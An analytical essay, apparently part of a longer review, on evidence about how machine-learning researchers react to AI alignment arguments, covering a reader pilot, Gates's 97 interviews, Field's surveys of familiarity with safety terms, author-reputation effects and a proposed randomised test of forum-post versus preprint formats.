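The effect of technical content is harder to separate from that of the author's standing. The readers' comments suggest that they wanted more technical content, but the top-rated series, by Steinhardt, is not especially technical. Steinhardt contrasts an "engineering" approach, which starts from existing ML systems and their failures, with a "philosophy" approach, which considers the limit of very advanced systems and takes thought experiments seriously. He argues that ML researchers undervalue the second. Readers who complained about philosophy therefore gave their top score to a partial defence of it. Steinhardt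 is an ML professor and began with examples from the readers' own field, and either fact could explain the score.

Several commenters thought readers were mainly reacting to how directly a text argued that AI could cause a catastrophe. Cotra and Carlsmith are probably the most direct, while the part of Steinhardt's series that participants read discusses the danger mostly in its last post. If the commenters were right, the low scores came from disagreement, which changing the layout would not remove. But Gates's talk was about alignment and existential risk throughout, and readers liked it.

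Carlsmith's talk may also have scored lower by comparison with Steinhardt's posts, which came immediately before it in the fixed reading order. Boredom is a less convincing explanation for the low scores, because Gates's talk was second to last.

A sample of 28 readers gives a reasonable idea of how each text did, but more readers would not have settled which explanation is right. Standing, technical content and directness vary between texts, and there were only eight texts. The writers with the least standing in machine learning also made the most direct arguments for catastrophic risk, so the effects of standing and directness are hard to separate.

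### Liking a text and changing one's mind

Commenters also questioned whether the scores measured anything useful. One commenter on the Alignment Forum copy pointed out that an article unrelated to AI risk could have won the contest. Others wanted to ask readers how much a text had changed their minds, either instead of or in addition to asking about agreement. One commenter guessed that an ML researcher who read Steinhardt would carry on as before, whereas one who watched Gates would at least learn that alignment was a real area of research.

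One commenter replied to this argument that a mild text might influence researchers slowly, by getting them to think about a subject and making them more receptive to stronger arguments months later. This reasoning alarmed another commenter, because people who choose arguments for their persuasiveness may stop checking whether those arguments are true. The first commenter answered that nobody had proposed saying anything false, and that drawing attention to a topic leaves readers free to reach their own conclusions.

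Another commenter thought the exercise assumed that the arguments were right and only needed better framing. Many participants already seemed to know the basic case for AI safety but not accept it, so finding out why would be more useful. Gates replied that the interviews had covered this, and that effective altruists and AI researchers probably have different goals. The objection also applies to preprints. If ML researchers ignore a post because they understand it and think it is wrong, a paper with the same argument will only make it more convenient for them to express that disagreement.

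### The 97 interviews

Gates interviewed 97 people in February and March 2022. According to *Interviews*, the project's website, 92 were selected at random from the previous year's NeurIPS or ICML submissions and five were recommended by others. About 76 per cent had heard of AI safety, but only 41 per cent had heard of AI alignment.

Gates put the central argument to them in ordinary language. In one example, a person tells an AI chief executive to maximise profit without exploiting people, running out of money or causing side effects. Programmers find it hard to turn wishes like these into something a system can optimise, so a highly intelligent system might pursue the wrong goal. Fifty-five interviewees called the argument valid at some point, including 30 who had not heard of alignment. The share who did so was about 53 per cent among those new to the subject and roughly 62 per cent among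 those who had heard of it. Evidently people could follow the idea without knowing its name once somebody explained it, though some who knew the name still didn't agree.

Five to six months later Gates emailed 86 of the interviewees, and 82 replied. Fifty-one per cent said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15 per cent said it had caused them to take new actions in their work. If all 82 answered both questions, that is about 42 people and 12 people. Even if the interview had no lasting effect on the beliefs of anyone who didn't reply, those 42 would still be about 43 per cent of the original 97 interviewees.

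These numbers are large for one conversation, but they are hard to interpret. The questions, whose wording is given in the companion report *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*, allowed only yes or no. A researcher who became more convinced that the worries were silly could truthfully have answered yes to the first. Gates both conducted the interviews and asked these questions, so some researchers may have said yes out of politeness. Without a comparison group, it's impossible to know how many would have changed their views anyway during a year of rapid progress in language models. According to the report, the effect may also have lasted longer for newcomers to the subject, though this was hard to tell.

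Thirteen of the 55 people whose answers were recorded were potentially interested in working on alignment. Gates was more likely to raise the subject with people who had seemed receptive, so the share among ML researchers in general was probably lower. Almost all of the 13 said they would need to learn more about the problem, or would need a more specific research question or an incentive to work on it. A well-written preprint or a forum post in ML vocabulary can supply specific questions, but academic incentives are harder to supply from a forum.

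The project team later turned 83 of the transcripts into a website with an interactive tour of the arguments. They announced it in *AI Risk Discussions website* and hoped people would forward it to technical AI researchers. The team seems not to have tested the website against a forum post or a paper.

### Familiarity with alignment terms

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Severin Field, 2025) reported a survey of 111 people with experience in machine learning. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) Field emailed about 1,090 people, mostly NeurIPS authors, and estimated that 10 per cent responded. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, a sixth worked in industry and a tenth were safety researchers, most of whom Field knew through a fellowship in Cambridge.

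Respondents rated how well they knew four concepts from AI safety and four from machine learning. The table shows the percentages who had never heard of a concept or had only heard of it:

| Concept | All respondents | Academics |
|---|---|---|
| The AI alignment problem | 33 | 30 |
| Scalable oversight: supervising systems more capable than people | 58 | 63 |
| Instrumental convergence: agents with different goals seek the same means, such as survival | 63 | 70 |
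| Coherent extrapolated volition: what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed | 77 | 80 |
| Empirical risk minimization: choosing the model with the lowest average error on the training data | 43 | 26 |
| Markov random fields: graphs of how variables depend on one another | 41 | 44 |

Almost everyone was familiar with the other two ML terms, machine-learning algorithms and logistic regression. The paper's abstract reports that only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence, but in the body that figure is the share who knew it well or fairly well. The table implies that 37 per cent knew at least a little about it. Many respondents were also unsure about specialised ML terms, so part of the gap exists because researchers often don't know the terms of subfields outside their own.

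The figures give some indication of whether appearing on arXiv makes an idea familiar. Scalable oversight is one of five problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Roytburg and Miller credit with turning philosophical worries into a technical agenda. Researchers at Google, OpenAI and two universities posted the paper on arXiv in 2016, and it is among the field's best known. Yet 63 per cent of Field's academics knew next to nothing about scalable oversight, so the paper had not made the phrase common knowledge among them. The share for instrumental convergence, a term from philosophy, was 70 per cent, a difference of about five people in a sample of 73. The comparison is rough, because someone may know the problem under another name, and Field did not ask where respondents had met any of the terms.

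Respondents who knew the safety terms tended to worry more. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15 per cent agreed that people could always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 per cent of the others. Field concluded that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research rather than from rejecting its premises. If that is right, more legible writing should make ML researchers more concerned.

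The evidence that reading about AI risk makes researchers more worried is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so each accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in the other. Worry may also lead to reading, since people who are worried about AI have more reason to read about it. The safety researchers in the sample both know the terms and worry more, which would produce some correlation even if reading had no effect.

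Field also ran a reading test, and assigned the texts at random. Each respondent read one of four passages:

- an excerpt from Russell's *Of Myths and Moonshine*, which had come fifth in the pilot;
- *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, Bill Joy's warning about several technologies;
- part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which presents a vivid scenario of the near future;
- a WIRED article on preventing malicious uses of AI, which served as a baseline because it doesn't mention existential risk.

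Respondents said before and after reading how much they agreed with nine statements, such as "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about". They became slightly more concerned on average, but the changes were too small to distinguish from chance, and the four passages had similar effects. Respondents found Russell's excerpt the most convincing. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 for each passage, so a moderate difference between the passages could easily have gone undetected. None of the passages came from a forum or a preprint, and they differ in content as much as the pilot's texts do.

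Field's result is hard to compare with the 51 per cent from the interviews because the two studies measured change differently. Gates asked people months later whether anything had changed, while Field compared two sets of ratings from a single sitting. Somebody might remember an interview as important and still give the same answers to all nine statements. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that conversation works better than reading, though that may well be true and would support the alignment researcher who sought out neuroscientists one by one instead of writing papers for them.

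### Recent interviews with leading researchers

More recent evidence suggests that leading ML researchers now share at least one of the alignment community's old worries. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, from companies such as Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta and universities including Berkeley, Princeton and Stanford. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. The academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that it would lead to explosive growth.

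Eliezer Yudkowsky was writing about systems that improve themselves long before most ML researchers took the idea seriously. The change in opinion shouldn't be credited to any format, though. The 25 people are a selected group of leading figures, and several work for organizations that were interested in the subject from the start. In the meantime, AI systems had also come to write much of their developers' code, and seeing this happen at work is probably more persuasive than any post or preprint.

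### The messenger effect

Researchers may also judge alignment work by the reputation of the community that produced it. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, told Transformer that academics used to regard the alignment community with suspicion, as they might someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". Krueger said LessWrong had a bad name among established researchers partly because of claims such as the idea that AIs might base decisions on what other, imagined AIs would do. Someone who associates the site with such claims may distrust a careful experiment published there.

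In the discussion of the pilot, one reader suggested repeating the test with the names swapped, so that Cotra's essay, for example, appeared under the name of a prominent ML researcher. The reader suspected that the recurring criticisms were about status, and that people call an argument "speculative" or "philosophical" when it comes from a stranger but deep when it comes from someone they respect. Gates agreed that standing in the field was important, but doubted that there would be enough time, money or willing researchers to run the test.

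The suspicion is plausible, but the pilot's data fit a simpler explanation equally well. Carlsmith is a philosopher and his talk was philosophical, so readers may have just been describing it accurately. Distinguishing between these explanations would require a test that changes the name but keeps the wording the same.

Critics may still take into account who wrote a piece of research after it has been converted into a paper. Transformer quotes a group of researchers who compared ML-format papers on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly works against its developers, with flawed research on ape language from 50 years ago. Part of their worry was that a small, overlapping set of authors from one close community had written most of the papers. The critics wanted more rigour because the risks were serious, and did not object to the concern about AI.

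### Studies of the publishing culture

Academic studies of the community suggest that the choice between posts and papers may matter less than its members assume. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues, treats research papers and web forums as two of the ways the community develops and passes on its ideas. On this account, an alignment paper can circulate among the same people as a forum post. Ahmed and colleagues also trace the community's influence to members who have taken jobs throughout the technology industry, universities and policy organisations, so an ML researcher may first hear an alignment argument from a colleague.

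When someone shared this study's abstract and introduction on LessWrong, a reader complained that the large blocks of text were hard to read and the main point was hard to find. The complaint fits David Reber's remark that each group struggles with the other's way of writing.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* examines what alignment papers give readers to judge them by. Its pilot coded ten papers on subjects such as red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) and interpretability. Nine substantively discussed limitations or remaining risks, four reported worst-case or adversarial results, and only one met the standard for transparency. None cited an independent replication, outside audit or external red-team study of its central claim, but because the sample was so small, the true share of papers that cite one could be as high as 28 per cent.

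The pilot didn't include a comparison group of ordinary ML papers, which may also rarely cite such checks. Its results still suggest that a sceptical ML researcher will often have to judge an alignment paper without anyone else's verification. That researcher may be tempted to rely on the author's name and institution instead, so a messenger effect could survive the move from a forum to arXiv.

### An experiment on format

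A test of format would show researchers the same text in two layouts and vary the named author separately. For example, the organisers could take six alignment posts, some experimental and some conceptual, and present each as an Alignment Forum page and as a two-column arXiv preprint, with identical text, figures and references. In each format, half the copies would name an invented professor at a leading ML department as the author, and half would name an invented independent writer. Each participant would read one version, assigned at random.

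Using invented names avoids attributing a post to a real professor who didn't write it, but it tests the effect of a job title more than the effect of fame. Afterwards, the organisers should tell participants about the deception and ask whether they recognised the post or looked it up, since the originals would be online.

Imagine that trust in the text, on a scale from 1 to 7, came out as follows:

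| | Forum page | Preprint |
|---|---|---|
| Independent writer | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| ML professor | 5.0 | 5.2 |

In this invented example, the preprint layout adds 0.6 points for the independent writer and 0.2 for the professor, an average of 0.4. The professor's name adds 1.0 on the forum and 0.6 in the preprint, an average of 0.8. The author's name would therefore matter twice as much as the format. Since the preprint would help unknown authors most, JanB's advice would be useful to newcomers but make little difference for professors.

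The number of participants limits what a survey of AI researchers can detect, but about 500 can be enough to detect a large effect. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) includes a randomised experiment in which AI researchers imagined that they worked at a technology company and had come to believe that its largest model had subjective experience. The experiment had 525 participants, with between 168 and 179 seeing each of three versions. On a scale from −2 (strong opposition) to 2 (strong support), their average answer was 0.52 in the control version and −0.60 in the version without safeguards.

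Liking scores in the Gates and Burns pilot had a standard deviation of about 1.1, judging from the standard error of 0.2 for 29 readers. With 520 participants, 260 would see each layout. The smallest average difference that such a test would detect four times out of five is then about

2.8 × 1.1 × √(2/260) ≈ 0.27 points.

A test with 28 people, split evenly, could reliably detect only a difference of at least about 1.2 points. It is harder to establish whether the layout helps unknown authors *more*, because that requires comparing two differences, each based on smaller groups. With 520 people, the test would reliably detect a gap of at least about 0.54 points between those two differences, so it might miss the 0.4-point gap in the invented table.

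Converting a forum post into a paper also involves more than changing its layout. A third version, rewritten in ML vocabulary but still on a forum page, would test the claim that a plain blog post for ML researchers works as well as a paper. If readers responded to it as well as to a rewritten preprint, authors could skip LaTeX and spend the time on the prose. Richard Ngo's rewritten paper on the alignment problem would be a natural text to include, and one commenter on the pilot was curious to see it tested.

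The choice of questions matters as much as the number of readers. The organisers could use a short comprehension test to measure whether researchers understood the text, and ask them separately whether they trusted it and would cite it. Six months later, they could email the researchers to ask whether they had used the idea, and how. Before any of this, they could show participants ten titles with their authors and websites and record which ones they opened. Gates and Field both gave people something to read, but most ML researchers who ignore a forum post do so before reading the first paragraph.
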